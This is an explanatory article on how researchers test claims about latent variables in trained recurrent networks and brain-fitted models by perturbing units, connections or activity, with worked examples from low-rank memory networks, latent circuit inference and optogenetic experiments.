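# Testing what a trained network's internal variables do by perturbing them

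## What is a perturbation test of a trained network?

A perturbation test checks a causal claim about a neural network by changing something inside the network. The experimenter uses the claim to predict how activity and output should evolve after the change, makes the change, and compares the result with the prediction. Researchers run these tests on artificial networks they have trained to perform a task and on artificial networks fitted to brain recordings. For networks fitted to recordings, they check the results against how living neurons respond to light or electric current.

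Training adjusts a large number of connection strengths until the network performs well, but nobody chooses the intermediate quantities that the network computes. An analyst can usually find some pattern in the trained network's activity that matches a meaningful variable, such as a remembered choice. Perturbation tests are needed because the network's computation may not depend on that pattern, and observing more activity may not show whether it does.

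### A network that remembers the last pulse

Most of the networks in this field are recurrent: their units feed back on one another, so activity goes on evolving after an input has ended. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, use a common form of the rate equation, the rule for how that activity changes:

τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(W r + V u + b)

Here r lists the activity of each of the N units, and dr/dt is the rate at which those activities change. W is a table of recurrent weights, in which the entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The outside inputs are u, the weights V set how strongly each input drives each unit, and b is a constant offset for each unit. Tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The term −r is a leak, which makes a unit that receives nothing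 lose about 63% of its activity in each time constant τ. For neurons, τ is a matter of milliseconds.

In a flip-flop task, a network receives brief positive and negative pulses at unpredictable times, and its output must always show the sign of the latest one. The pulses may come seconds apart, but a pulse's effect on a single unit fades within milliseconds, so feedback between units has to maintain the memory.

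A network simple enough to solve by hand can do it. Let every recurrent weight equal 2/N and every offset equal zero. Each unit then receives twice the average activity of the whole population. Write κ for that average. Between pulses, averaging the rate equation over all units gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(2κ)

The average stays constant when κ = tanh(2κ), which happens at zero and at about ±0.96. Zero is unstable because any small deviation from it grows, but the other two values are stable. A strong enough pulse moves the network to the stable value with the same sign as the pulse, and the network stays there until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives.

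The *state* of this small network is the activity of all N units at one moment, treated as a point in N-dimensional space. The average κ is a *latent variable*, a single quantity computed from many units. In general, a latent variable is a weighted sum in which some units count more than others. An *axis* is a direction in the space of states, and the axis for κ is the direction in which all units rise together. An experimenter can read activity along this axis by computing the average, or push activity along it by adding the same amount to every unit. The two stable states are *attractors*, which means that activity returns to them after a small push.

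Training produces less tidy weights but similar dynamics. Dinc and colleagues trained a network to hold two such memories at once, one for each input channel. Its activity settled into one of four attractors, one per combination of remembered signs, in a plane spanned by two latent variables. When they applied an input to the first channel, two of the attractors disappeared.

### Correlation, and setting a variable from outside

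A latent variable may predict the output on every trial without driving it, because something else may drive both. Dinc and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice that saw a "Go" or a "NoGo" stimulus, waited through a brief delay, and then either licked a spout or refrained. On correct trials, the mice always licked after the Go stimulus. The stimulus evoked activity in visual areas and also, by some route, triggered the lick, so activity in one region could predict licking perfectly even if the mouse would lick just as well without that region. A decoder (a statistical model trained to predict a variable from the activity) cannot distinguish this case from one in which the region drives the lick. Dinc and colleagues caution that successful decoding does not by itself imply causal communication. A unit in an artificial network can likewise follow a variable closely without influencing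 it.

The solution is to set the variable instead of observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(B = 0) for forcing a variable B to zero from outside, which cuts B off from whatever normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism in place. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a question that we can answer by setting a variable but not by observing it.

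Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are each either on or off in a given trial. Under a feedforward hypothesis, outside input switches A on with probability p₀, and A always switches B on. Under a recurrent hypothesis, each area has an independent input, which arrives with the smaller probability p₁ = 1 − √(1 − p₀), and whichever area comes on switches on the other. The chance that at least one of the two inputs arrives is 1 − (1 − p₁)², which equals p₀. So under both hypotheses the two areas are on together in a fraction p₀ of trials and off together in the rest, and the hypotheses can't be distinguished by observing more trials.

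Under the feedforward hypothesis, forcing B off does not affect A, which still comes on with probability p₀. Under the recurrent hypothesis, A loses the input from B and comes on only with probability p₁. If p₀ is 50%, p₁ is about 29%, a difference that an experiment could detect. Selecting ordinary trials in which B was off would not distinguish them, because A is also off in all of those trials under both hypotheses.

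The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of causation on this idea. In his interventionist account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. He requires that an intervention affect Y only through X and that it not be correlated with other causes of Y. If a current meant for one group of units leaks into their neighbours, it breaks the first requirement, and the experimenter can learn little about that group from a change in the output.

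### Light as the intervention

Optogenetics, the control of neurons by light, is the most precise tool for this purpose in living tissue. The Nobel Assembly awarded the 2026 prize to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for the discoveries behind it (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026). The method uses channelrhodopsins, proteins from a single-celled alga that open a channel through the cell membrane under blue light and let ions in. According to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), Deisseroth's team put the gene for one of these proteins into rat neurons and showed in 2005 that flashes of light could trigger nerve signals with millisecond precision; the approach worked in living mice two years later. Experimenters can restrict the gene to one type of cell, such as excitatory or inhibitory neurons. To silence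 a patch of cortex, they often excite its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the cells around them.

To simulate the light, researchers add a current to the input of chosen model units. Sourmpis and colleagues match each unit in their model to one recorded neuron, so they know which area it stands for and whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. They inject current into an area's excitatory units to activate it, or into its inhibitory units to inactivate it. In their tests on purely simulated circuits, the current lasted 40 milliseconds, centred on the stimulus. In a model of mouse cortex, they tapered some of the currents because an abrupt end can set off a rebound of activity.

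The strength of the current is harder to choose. Sourmpis and colleagues trained the connections without the perturbed trials, but for the mouse data they chose the light strength at which their model best reproduced the recorded rate of licking. Because the test data helped set this one number, the test is a little easier to pass than if the prediction were fully blind.

### The steps of a test

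A perturbation test begins with a causal claim. For the hand-built memory network, the claim is that the average κ *is* the memory, so changing κ should change what the network remembers. A rival claim might be that the memory is stored elsewhere and κ only reflects it.

Before perturbing the network, the experimenter uses the claim to predict a trajectory and an output. Suppose the last pulse was positive and κ is 0.96. Subtracting 0.76 from every unit lowers κ to 0.2, still above the unstable point at zero, and the equation predicts that κ will climb back, passing 0.9 after about four time constants. Subtracting 1.16 from every unit lowers κ to −0.2. κ should then fall to the lower attractor, passing −0.9 after about the same time, and the output should change sign and stay changed. Under the rival claim, κ should recover in both cases.

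The experimenter next chooses a control perturbation to find out whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. In this network, a good control subtracts 1.16 from half of the units and adds 1.16 to the other half. This moves each unit as far as before but leaves κ unchanged. According to the equation, the differences between units should fade with time constant τ and the output should keep its sign. After making predictions for both perturbations, the experimenter intervenes and compares whole trajectories as well as final outputs with the predictions, since a wrong account of the mechanism can easily get a two-way output right by luck.

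*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) reports a perturbation test on trained networks whose activity jumps at random between two clusters of states. The test examined the claim that a small group of "kick neurons", driven by noise that other units accumulate, triggers the jumps. The researchers started runs from the same states with identical random noise and continued them for 60 time steps, leaving the group alone in some runs and suppressing or amplifying it in others. Suppressing the group stopped the jumps, and amplifying it pushed the activity past the opposite cluster. Manipulating neurons outside the populations that accumulate the noise left the jumps intact. Because the runs shared the same starting states and noise, only the intervention can explain the differences between them.

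Controls take different forms. For its tests of single neurons, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) compares the effect of silencing chosen neurons with the average effect of silencing randomly selected ones over five draws. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) instead swaps which part of the network's state is randomised and which is preserved. Its networks typically took about 250 steps to converge on a solution from a cold start, and about 50 when started from a state saved from a converged run. Randomising everything in that state except a few latent dimensions left convergence at about 50 steps. Randomising only those few dimensions raised it to about 250. Without the second result, a reader could suspect that preserving almost any part of the saved state would have been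 enough.

### Claims about a network and claims about a brain

An experimenter can directly settle a claim about an artificial network, because they can measure and change every unit and connection, and can run a trial twice with the same random numbers, once with the perturbation and once without. Sourmpis and colleagues did this with a network fitted to recordings from mice that lick for water after a touch to a whisker. In one simulated trial, the model licked. When they reran the trial with the same random numbers but inactivated the model's whisker area of sensory cortex, it did not lick. This shows that activity in those units mattered to the model's lick on that trial.

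Finding out whether the same holds for a mouse requires an experiment on the mouse. A fitted network reproduces recorded activity, but the two-area example shows that quite different wiring can produce the same activity. Silencing area B inside a fitted network reveals which wiring the fitting procedure happened to arrive at. If the response agrees with the analyst's theory of the model, that theory is right, but the tissue could still work the other way. Even networks that match ordinary recordings very closely can respond to perturbations very differently from the tissue.

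A test of a claim about a brain therefore needs a perturbation of the brain, and the comparison is usually coarser than in a network. No two trials with an animal are identical, so experimenters compare averages over many trials. In the mouse sessions that Sourmpis and colleagues used, the original experimenters recorded only behaviour while the light was on. The model's predictions of how often the mice licked could therefore be checked, but not its predictions of individual neurons' activity during the light.

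Some projects plan from the start to perturb a model first and then a brain. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes a model of visual cortex in which simulated electrical stimulation affects each unit according to its distance from the electrode. The researchers tried out candidate images and stimulation sites in the model, then used the images in experiments on living primates to see whether stimulating a site would bias what the animal reported seeing in the direction expected from the site's tuning.

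Other work stops after the first stage. Sourmpis and colleagues also used one fitted network to pick out a few dozen neurons whose stimulation should increase or reduce jaw movement. They tested this by stimulating the neurons in a second network, trained on the mouse recordings, that stood in for the animal, and the movement changed as predicted. This is good evidence that the method can find influential neurons in a system whose workings are known, but nobody has yet tried it on a mouse.

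## How can a unit track a variable without influencing it?

A unit's incoming connections determine what it tracks, and its outgoing connections determine what it influences. Training can set these separately, so a unit may track a variable on every trial even though computing that variable doesn't depend on the unit. This could not happen in the hand-built memory network, where every unit had the same incoming and outgoing weights. Dinc and colleagues provide a framework for networks in which the units differ.

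### Embedding weights and encoding weights

The framework begins by writing the table of recurrent weights as a sum of a few products. With one latent variable there is one product:

W_ij = m_i n_j / N

With one latent variable, the connection from unit j to unit i has strength m_i n_j / N, where m_i belongs to the receiving unit, n_j belongs to the sending unit, and N is the number of units. The m's are the *embedding weights* and the n's are the *encoding weights*. With K latent variables, each has its own m's and n's, and the table of connection strengths, W, is the sum of the K tables they produce. Such a table is called low-rank. With 100 units and two latent variables, W has 10,000 entries, but 400 numbers determine all of them.

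Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied networks whose weights are the sum of a low-rank part and a random part in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017). They noted that several earlier methods of designing networks, including John Hopfield's 1982 memory networks, had independently arrived at low-rank weights. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) showed that a network of rank R has R collective variables with their own equations of motion. With enough distinct populations of units, those equations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamics.

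In the version that Dinc and colleagues use, the latent variable is an average of activity in which each unit counts in proportion to its encoding weight:

κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j r_j

The total that unit i receives from the other units is Σ_j W_ij r_j, which equals m_i κ. Leaving out external inputs and offsets, the rate equation for one unit becomes

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + tanh(m_i κ)

The rest of the network therefore affects a unit only through κ. To find how κ itself changes, multiply this equation by n_i/N and add up over all units:

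τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_i n_i tanh(m_i κ)

The individual activities no longer appear in the equation, so the present value of κ is enough to calculate its future values. Setting every m_i to 2 and every n_i to 1 recovers the equation of the hand-built network.

This derivation requires all units to share the time constant τ. If each unit had its own, the leak terms would add up to a differently weighted average, and the equation for κ would still contain the activities of individual units. Neurons in a brain have different time constants, so a closed equation for κ can at best be an approximation for them.

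The two lists of weights are also not unique. Doubling every m and halving every n leaves the connections unchanged, and so does any reversible mixing of several latent variables. Dinc and colleagues chose one set of latent variables by fitting them to the network's outputs, so that each matched one remembered bit. If a unit's encoding weights are all zero, they stay zero under any such rescaling or mixing. Whether a unit contributes to the latent variables therefore doesn't depend on which set the analyst chooses.

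### What a push does to the latent variable

Suppose an experimenter suddenly changes the activity of each unit i by an amount Δr_i. The latent variable changes by

Δκ = (1/N) Σ_i n_i Δr_i

We can split any push into a part along n and a part perpendicular to n. This sum is zero for the perpendicular part.

To see what happens to the remainder, compare two copies of the network that have the same κ but differ by such a push. Because κ is the same, each unit has the same tanh term in both copies. Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's leaves only the leak:

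τ dΔr/dt = −Δr, and so Δr(t) = Δr(0) e^(−t/τ)

After three time constants, about 5% of the difference is left. The memory network that Dinc and colleagues simulated has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so this takes 30 milliseconds.

In a network of N units with K latent variables, pushes along K directions have a lasting effect, and pushes along the other N − K fade. With 100 units and two latent variables, 98 of 100 independent directions have no lasting effect, and on average only 2% of a random push's squared length lies along the two that do. Dinc and colleagues derive their main prediction for brain experiments from this. Activity may spread over very many dimensions, but the pushes that change behaviour should lie in a much smaller space. A proper test would require stimulating thousands of individually chosen cells with light.

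This result concerns changes in activity, but a current acts inside the tanh, where a unit close to saturation responds less than one near zero. So a pattern of current at right angles to n can produce a change in activity that is not at right angles to n, unless the current reaches only units with zero encoding weight. The encoding weights of two latent variables may also overlap, in which case a push along one variable's weights moves both variables. Dinc and colleagues therefore advise treating an intervention as acting on the whole set of latent variables instead of on one of them.

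Whether a push can move the latent variable also depends on the form of the rate equation. In the networks of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, the state is the list of input currents to the units, and the tanh acts on each current before the weights do. A push outside the space of the latent variables and inputs still decays with the units' time constant, but while it lasts it alters the firing rates and can move the latent variable. A large enough push of this kind could conceivably move a memory from one attractor to another, which could not happen in the equation that Dinc and colleagues use.

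### Four units with the same tuning

A network of four units is small enough to check by hand. Let m = (1, 1, 1, 1) and n = (4, 4, 0, 0). Units 1 and 2 then send a connection of strength 1 to every unit, themselves included, and units 3 and 4 send nothing. The latent variable is κ = (4r₁ + 4r₂)/4 = r₁ + r₂, and its equation of motion is

τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ)

The right-hand side is zero at κ = 0, which is unstable, and at about ±1.915, which are the two attractors. In the positive state every unit has an activity of tanh(1.915), or about 0.96.

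All four units have the same embedding weight, so they have the same tuning. When κ changes slowly compared with τ, each unit's activity is close to tanh(κ). An experimenter who only recorded the network while it held its memories could not tell the units apart, and could read the memory from units 3 and 4 just as well as from units 1 and 2.

If we start the network in the positive state and reverse the activity of units 1 and 2, from 0.96 to −0.96, the latent variable jumps from 1.915 to −1.915. That value is the other attractor, so the variable stays there and the memory is reversed. Units 3 and 4 are still positive just after the jump, but the signal they receive has changed sign, so they cross zero after about 0.7 time constants and settle at −0.96.

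Reversing units 3 and 4 instead perturbs the network by exactly the same amount, but κ stays at 1.915 because neither unit appears in the sum r₁ + r₂. The two units still receive a positive signal, so they cross back through zero after 0.7 time constants and are within 0.1 of their original value after three.

Suppose next that the experimenter sets unit 1 alone to zero, then lets the network run freely. The latent variable κ falls to 0.96, which is still above the unstable point at zero, so it climbs back, passing 1.8 after about three time constants. The final memory is unchanged, as it was for unit 3, even though unit 1 was supplying half of κ. The perturbation was too small to carry κ past zero. Even reversing unit 1 completely would only bring κ to zero, from which it could move in either direction.

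So a null result does not prove that a unit is irrelevant. In a network of 100 units with similar encoding weights, each unit supplies about 1% of the latent variable κ, so silencing almost any single unit should leave the memory intact. Tracking κ during the test is more informative than waiting for the outcome, because κ drops by half when unit 1 is set to zero and does not change when unit 3 is. Perturbing units together also helps, because perturbing units 1 and 2 jointly can change the outcome more easily than perturbing either alone.

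How long the change lasts also matters. If the experimenter holds unit 1 at zero, unit 2 cannot sustain the memory by itself. The latent variable falls to about 0.5 after five time constants and keeps drifting towards zero. When the experimenter releases unit 1, the latent variable recovers if the network has no noise, but with noise it may already have crossed to the other side of zero.

Pushing units 1 and 2 by equal and opposite amounts would also give a null result, because the pushes cancel in κ, as the control perturbation does in the hand-built network.

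### Redundant units in a trained network

Dinc and colleagues made the same comparison in a larger network. They trained a 100-unit network on the two-channel flip-flop task, then added 100 *redundant* units, which can have embedding weights but have no encoding weights. They set each new embedding weight randomly to −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, so each latent variable drove about 20 of the new units.

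With only these weights, the redundant units would send no connections, and the outcome would be known in advance. The researchers therefore added random connections among all 200 units, with about twice the spread of the structured ones. The redundant units then influenced the original "coding" units, and the proof no longer strictly guaranteed that perturbations to the redundant units would fade.

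They chose the pulses using only information that an experimenter could get from the units' tuning. They set the sign of each unit's current according to the sign of its embedding weight for one latent variable, which can be read from the unit's tuning curve. Both pulses were meant to flip one of the two remembered bits. The pulse to the coding units lasted 5 milliseconds, a single step of the simulation, and the pulse to the redundant units lasted 100 milliseconds.

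The 5-millisecond pulse flipped the bit, and the new memory could soon be read from both groups of units. The pulse to the redundant units, 20 times as long, did not change the memory. While it lasted, a linear readout trained on the redundant units gave the wrong answer, but a readout from the coding units stayed correct. When the pulse ended, the redundant units quickly returned to activity matching the original memory. An experimenter recording only from the redundant units would have seen the apparent memory change during the pulse, and could have concluded that the pulse had changed the memory itself.

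The random connections did so little because they were unrelated to the pattern that maintains the memory. They excited some coding units and inhibited others, and these effects largely cancel in an average weighted by n. They were also too weak to sustain activity on their own. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic express the strength of random weights as a number g. In a purely random network, activity dies out if g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically if g is above 1. In this simulation g was 0.7. Dinc and colleagues note that much stronger random connections would overwhelm the memory.

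This illustration used one trained network and one starting memory, so we cannot infer from it how often a pulse to redundant units would fail in networks of other sizes or with other random weights.

### Why tuning and wiring can both miss it

When the latent variables change slowly, the tuning curve of a unit in this kind of network is

r_i = tanh(Σ_p m_i^(p) κ_p)

The encoding weights do not appear in this curve, so measuring it, however precisely, can reveal only the embedding weights. A redundant unit can have exactly the same curve as a unit that the memory depends on.

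The encoding weights affect the wiring, since they set the strengths of the connections that a unit sends out. In the four-unit network, a wiring diagram would show that units 3 and 4 can't influence the variable, because they have no outgoing connections. In the 200-unit network, it would show connections running in every direction, including many strong ones from redundant units to coding units. The random weights are spread twice as widely as the structured ones, so the structured part accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in connection strength. An analyst looking at one connection, or at how strongly a unit connects to others overall, would learn very little about the unit's role.

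The information is still present in the complete table of weights. The structured part consists of only two patterns, each spanning thousands of connections, while the random part is spread thinly across 200 patterns. At the strengths in this simulation, a standard matrix decomposition should recover the two structured patterns. Someone studying an artificial network can use this method because they know every weight exactly. It is much less useful to an experimenter who has only a map of which neurons touch which, or the connections of a small sample of cells.

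### How often redundant units arise

Dinc and colleagues deliberately added the redundant units in this demonstration. They also looked for such units in 50 networks of 100 units, trained on a three-bit version of the memory task, and found few, if any. Some units had encoding and embedding weights both near zero, so they neither followed the memory nor contributed to it. Among the rest, units with large embedding weights generally had large encoding weights too. The correlations between the encoding, embedding and input weights were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97.

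A memory of this type more or less requires the two lists to overlap. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that two stable states appear once the overlap, (1/N) Σ m_i n_i, exceeds 1. In the four-unit network the overlap is 2, all of it from units 1 and 2. Training for a single task also creates no pressure for a unit to follow a variable if nothing uses that unit's activity. Tuning may therefore be a fairly good guide to which units matter in such a network, though an analyst would still have to check.

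There is more reason to expect redundant units in a brain. Dinc and colleagues suggest that one region might use them to send its results to another, whose neurons might then reflect a variable computed entirely elsewhere. Those neurons would be redundant only for that computation. If the output of the four-unit network were the average of all four units, reversing units 3 and 4 would briefly bring the output to zero without changing the memory. Whether a unit has any influence therefore depends on which quantity the experimenter measures, and a unit with no effect on a memory may be essential for reporting it.

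Dinc and colleagues cite supporting evidence from an experiment on the visual cortex of mice. The mice had to lick a spout only when tilted lines appeared on a screen, according to *Null and Noteworthy* in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The experimenters recorded which neurons responded to the lines, then used light to activate either those neurons or a random set. Bounds and Adesnik (2025) report in *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on a stimulus detection* that activating the highly responsive neurons did not change behaviour more than activating random ones. The best predictor of a group's effect on perception was how much it changed activity in the network.

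This fits the framework fairly well, because units in a low-rank network can affect each other only through the latent variables, so those with large encoding weights have the most effect on the network. But Bounds and Adesnik interpret their result differently. They argue that downstream regions add up activity from visual cortex without giving the more informative neurons extra weight. If so, the well-tuned neurons are not redundant, since each counts as much as any other neuron. The experiment is good evidence that tuning is a poor guide to influence in this task, but it does not show that the mouse cortex contains neurons that track the stimulus without influencing the decision.

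## How is a claim about a latent variable tested inside the network?

A latent variable, like a well-tuned unit, may play no part in the computation. To test whether it does, the analyst needs a model of how it acts on other latent variables and a way to translate that model into changes to the network. Langdon and Engel (2025) developed both in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, for networks that make decisions about coloured moving dots.

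Each trial begins with a cue that indicates whether colour or motion matters. After a short delay, the network receives evidence about both. Red dots and rightward motion each call for a right choice, while green dots and leftward motion each call for a left choice. If red dots drift left, the correct choice depends on the cue. The strength of the evidence, called its coherence, varies separately for colour and motion from trial to trial.

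Langdon and Engel's main example is a network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. Two inputs carry the cue, four carry the evidence (left motion, right motion, red and green), and two outputs stand for the choices. The activity y changes according to

τ dy/dt = −y + [W y + V u]₊

As before, W contains the recurrent weights, V the input weights and u the inputs. The brackets with a plus sign stand for the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit's activity cannot become negative.

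### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

The latent circuit model describes the 50 activities with eight latent variables, x, which are the nodes of a small circuit:

y = Q x

τ dx/dt = −x + [w x + v u]₊

z = w_out x

Here w, v and w_out are the small circuit's own recurrent, input and output weights, and z is the choice output. Q is a table with 50 rows and eight columns. Its column qᵢ is the pattern of activity across the 50 units when node i alone is active. The columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, so QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. Two of the nodes stand for the contexts, two for the directions of motion, two for the colours and two for the choices. The input a node receives or the output it drives determines what it stands for.

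The fitting procedure simulates the small circuit on every trial, uses Q to expand its eight activities into 50, and compares the result with the large network's activity. It also compares the small circuit's choices with the large network's, then adjusts Q and all the small circuit's weights to reduce the sum of the two errors. It never uses W. Because x comes from a simulation, the small circuit has to generate whole trajectories by itself, whereas ordinary dimensionality reduction only has to summarise trajectories that already exist.

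The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on held-out trials, close to the 97.9% that the best possible eight-dimensional summary captures.

In the fitted circuit, the red and right-motion nodes excite the right-choice node, and the green and left-motion nodes excite the left-choice node. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes. Langdon and Engel therefore claim that the network ignores the irrelevant evidence by suppressing it before it reaches the choice nodes.

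Langdon and Engel checked whether the task alone could have forced the fitting procedure into this arrangement. They shuffled the recorded activity among the trial conditions, kept the inputs and correct outputs in place, and fitted new circuits. These circuits still performed the task accurately, but their connections varied more, so the network's activity constrains the fitted connections beyond what the task requires.

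### From the small circuit's connections to the network's

If the fit were perfect, y would equal Qx at every moment, and so dy/dt would equal Q dx/dt. Substituting the two rate equations, and cancelling the leak terms, gives

[W Q x + V u]₊ = Q [w x + v u]₊

Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ removes Q from the right:

Qᵀ [W Q x + V u]₊ = [w x + v u]₊

Wherever everything inside the brackets is positive, the ReLU changes nothing and we can drop it:

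QᵀW Q x + QᵀV u = w x + v u

If this holds across a full range of values of x and u, the terms that multiply x must be equal, and so must those that multiply u:

QᵀW Q = w and QᵀV = v

We calculate the connection from node j to node i by passing node j's activity pattern through the network's recurrent weight matrix W and measuring how much of the result lies along node i's pattern. W does not have to be low-rank, because this relation fixes only 64 weighted sums of the network's 2,500 recurrent weights.

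Several of these steps are approximate. The fit leaves 4% of the variance unexplained, so y only roughly equals Qx. Dropping the ReLU is valid only where every unit is above its threshold. Langdon and Engel argue that this holds when x is close to zero and the inputs and input weights are positive. Equating the terms also requires x and u to vary freely in every direction, but the task produces only a limited set of combinations. Langdon and Engel acknowledge that this assumption probably fails in part.

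They therefore checked the relation against the network's real weights. The entries of QᵀWQ correlated with those of w at 0.89. This is good evidence that the small circuit's wiring is present in the large network, because the fitting procedure did not use W. The relation also held when they trained networks with a smooth version of the ReLU and fitted them with circuits that used the standard ReLU.

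It also tells an experimenter how to change one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. To change the connection from node j to node i by an amount δ, we add δ qᵢqⱼᵀ to W. The product qᵢqⱼᵀ is a table like those that make up low-rank weights, with qᵢ as the embedding weights and qⱼ as the encoding weights. Then

Qᵀ(W + δ qᵢqⱼᵀ)Q = w + δ eᵢeⱼᵀ

where eᵢeⱼᵀ is a table with a one in row i and column j and zeros everywhere else. All the other connections between nodes stay as they were. The change has *rank one*, because every row of the added table is a multiple of the same row.

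For example, suppose a network has four units and two nodes. Node 1's pattern covers units 1 and 2 equally, and node 2's covers units 3 and 4 equally. Each nonzero entry of Q is then 1/√2. To weaken the connection from node 1 to node 2 by 0.2, we subtract 0.1 from each of the four connections from units 1 and 2 to units 3 and 4. If we instead raised two of those connections by 0.1 and lowered the other two by 0.1, the individual weights would change just as much, but the connection between the nodes would stay the same.

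The translation works for nodes but not necessarily for individual units. In the earlier four-unit memory network, only units 1 and 2 sent connections, but all four units had the same tuning. A one-node circuit fitted to their activity would give each unit an entry of ½ in Q. QᵀWQ then equals 2, the correct strength of the feedback. To lower it by 0.5, we would subtract 0.125 from all 16 connections, including those from units 3 and 4, which previously had no influence. When all four units have activity r, each would then receive 1.5r instead of 2r, exactly as the one-node circuit predicts. The test would succeed even though half the units in the node's pattern contribute nothing to the memory, so its success supports a claim about the node as a whole.

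### Changing two connections

Langdon and Engel tested the claim about suppression by weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the two colour nodes. If this inhibition keeps colour from affecting choices on motion trials, weakening it should make the network respond to colour on those trials. On a chart with motion strength on one axis and colour strength on the other, the boundary between left and right choices on motion trials normally depends on motion alone. With weaker inhibition, the boundary should rotate because strong colour evidence can now outweigh weak motion evidence. It rotated in the small circuit, and also in the 50-unit network after the corresponding rank-one change.

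Weakening the excitation from the red node to the right-choice node should make right choices less frequent on colour trials, and it did so in both the small circuit and the large network.

Pushing activity, or swapping it between trials, leaves the connections unchanged, so it shows only where the activity goes next under the network's existing rules. Langdon and Engel tested a prediction about the rules themselves by changing a connection. The effect of either change could not be predicted from an account that correctly described the network's trajectories but not the connections behind them.

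However, they judged the agreement by eye, showing the choice patterns of the small circuit and the large network side by side and calling the effects "similar" without measuring how closely the two agree. The evidence is therefore strong for the direction of each effect but weak for its size. Their main results also include no control change of equal size, such as the pattern of raised and lowered weights in the four-unit example. A control would have shown how specific the effects are, though it matters less for these predictions than for a simple loss of accuracy, because random damage would be unlikely to make a network respond to colour only on motion trials.

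A small circuit can capture a network's main dynamics and still omit connections that make the network accurate and adaptable. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, the researchers clamped low-dimensional activity and confirmed that the dominant latent dynamics were causally important, but identifying those dynamics was not enough to find the parts of the circuit that most influenced performance.

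### Equal pushes along two axes

A decoder and a latent circuit can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same activity. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to predict the direction and strength of motion from the activity of their network's units, and it accounted for 53% of the variance on held-out data. The decoder's weights define an axis in the space of states. Activity along this axis reflected motion as strongly on colour trials, when motion was irrelevant, as on motion trials. The latent circuit gives a different motion axis, the difference between the columns of Q for right and left motion. Along that axis, the response to motion was much weaker on colour trials than on motion trials.

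The decoder suggests that the network does not suppress irrelevant motion, while the latent circuit suggests that it does. To compare the two axes, Langdon and Engel pushed the network's activity by the same amount along each. If the network uses activity along an axis as evidence about motion, a push towards "right" should produce more right choices on motion trials. Pushing along the latent circuit's axis shifted the boundary between left and right choices as predicted, but pushing along the decoder's axis had little effect.

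The proposed explanation is that a decoder trades relevance to behaviour for accuracy. It recovers motion on every trial best by using directions the cue doesn't affect. If the network works by suppressing irrelevant evidence, those directions are the least likely to drive its choices.

This comparison is more convincing than the decoder's accuracy or the circuit's fit alone, because either axis could have failed it. But it doesn't show that every axis found by regression is inert, because Langdon and Engel pushed activity along the weights that best recover motion from it, and those weights generally differ from the pattern of activity that motion evokes.

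### Do networks and brains suppress irrelevant evidence?

Before the latent circuit model, the leading account of this task held that suppression was unnecessary. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to judge either the colour or the motion of dots. They recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a region involved in choosing eye movements. They then used regression to estimate how much each unit's firing depended on motion, colour, context and choice, and turned the results into four axes.

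Irrelevant evidence moved activity along these axes almost as far as relevant evidence did. In one monkey, strong motion on colour trials produced a larger response along the motion axis than moderate motion on motion trials. Yet the monkey's choices depended heavily on the moderate relevant motion and hardly at all on the strong irrelevant motion. Mante and colleagues concluded that the brain does not filter out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex, although the colour signals in the second monkey were ambiguous. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) used a newer method and again found that prefrontal cortex encoded both relevant and irrelevant evidence.

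To find out how a network could ignore evidence that it does not suppress, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the task. In each context, the network had a line of nearly stable states, and its position along the line recorded the evidence so far. They started the network at points on this line, gave it one-millisecond pulses of colour or motion, and watched the activity settle. A motion pulse at first moved the activity about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the activity settled, the movement grew in the motion context and reversed in the colour context.

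Two variables are enough to reproduce this. Let a be the position along the line and b the distance from it, and measure time in units of the time constant:

da/dt = c b

db/dt = −b

As b fades to zero, it changes a by c times the starting value of b. If a pulse takes the network from zero to a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, then a ends at 0.5 + 0.5c. If the cue sets c to 1 on motion trials and to −1 on colour trials, a ends at 1 on motion trials and at zero on colour trials, even though the activity just after the pulse is identical. The pulse's final effect on a is the sum of its two components, weighted by 1 and c. Mante and colleagues call the weights (1, c) the *selection vector*. In their network, the context changed the selection vector but not the inputs.

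Langdon and Engel looked for a selection vector in their own networks and found one. They argue that the selection vector describes the dynamics close to a stable state, and that inhibition between nodes is the wiring that produces those dynamics, so the two accounts describe one mechanism at different levels. This is plausible, since a theory can describe dynamics without specifying the connections.

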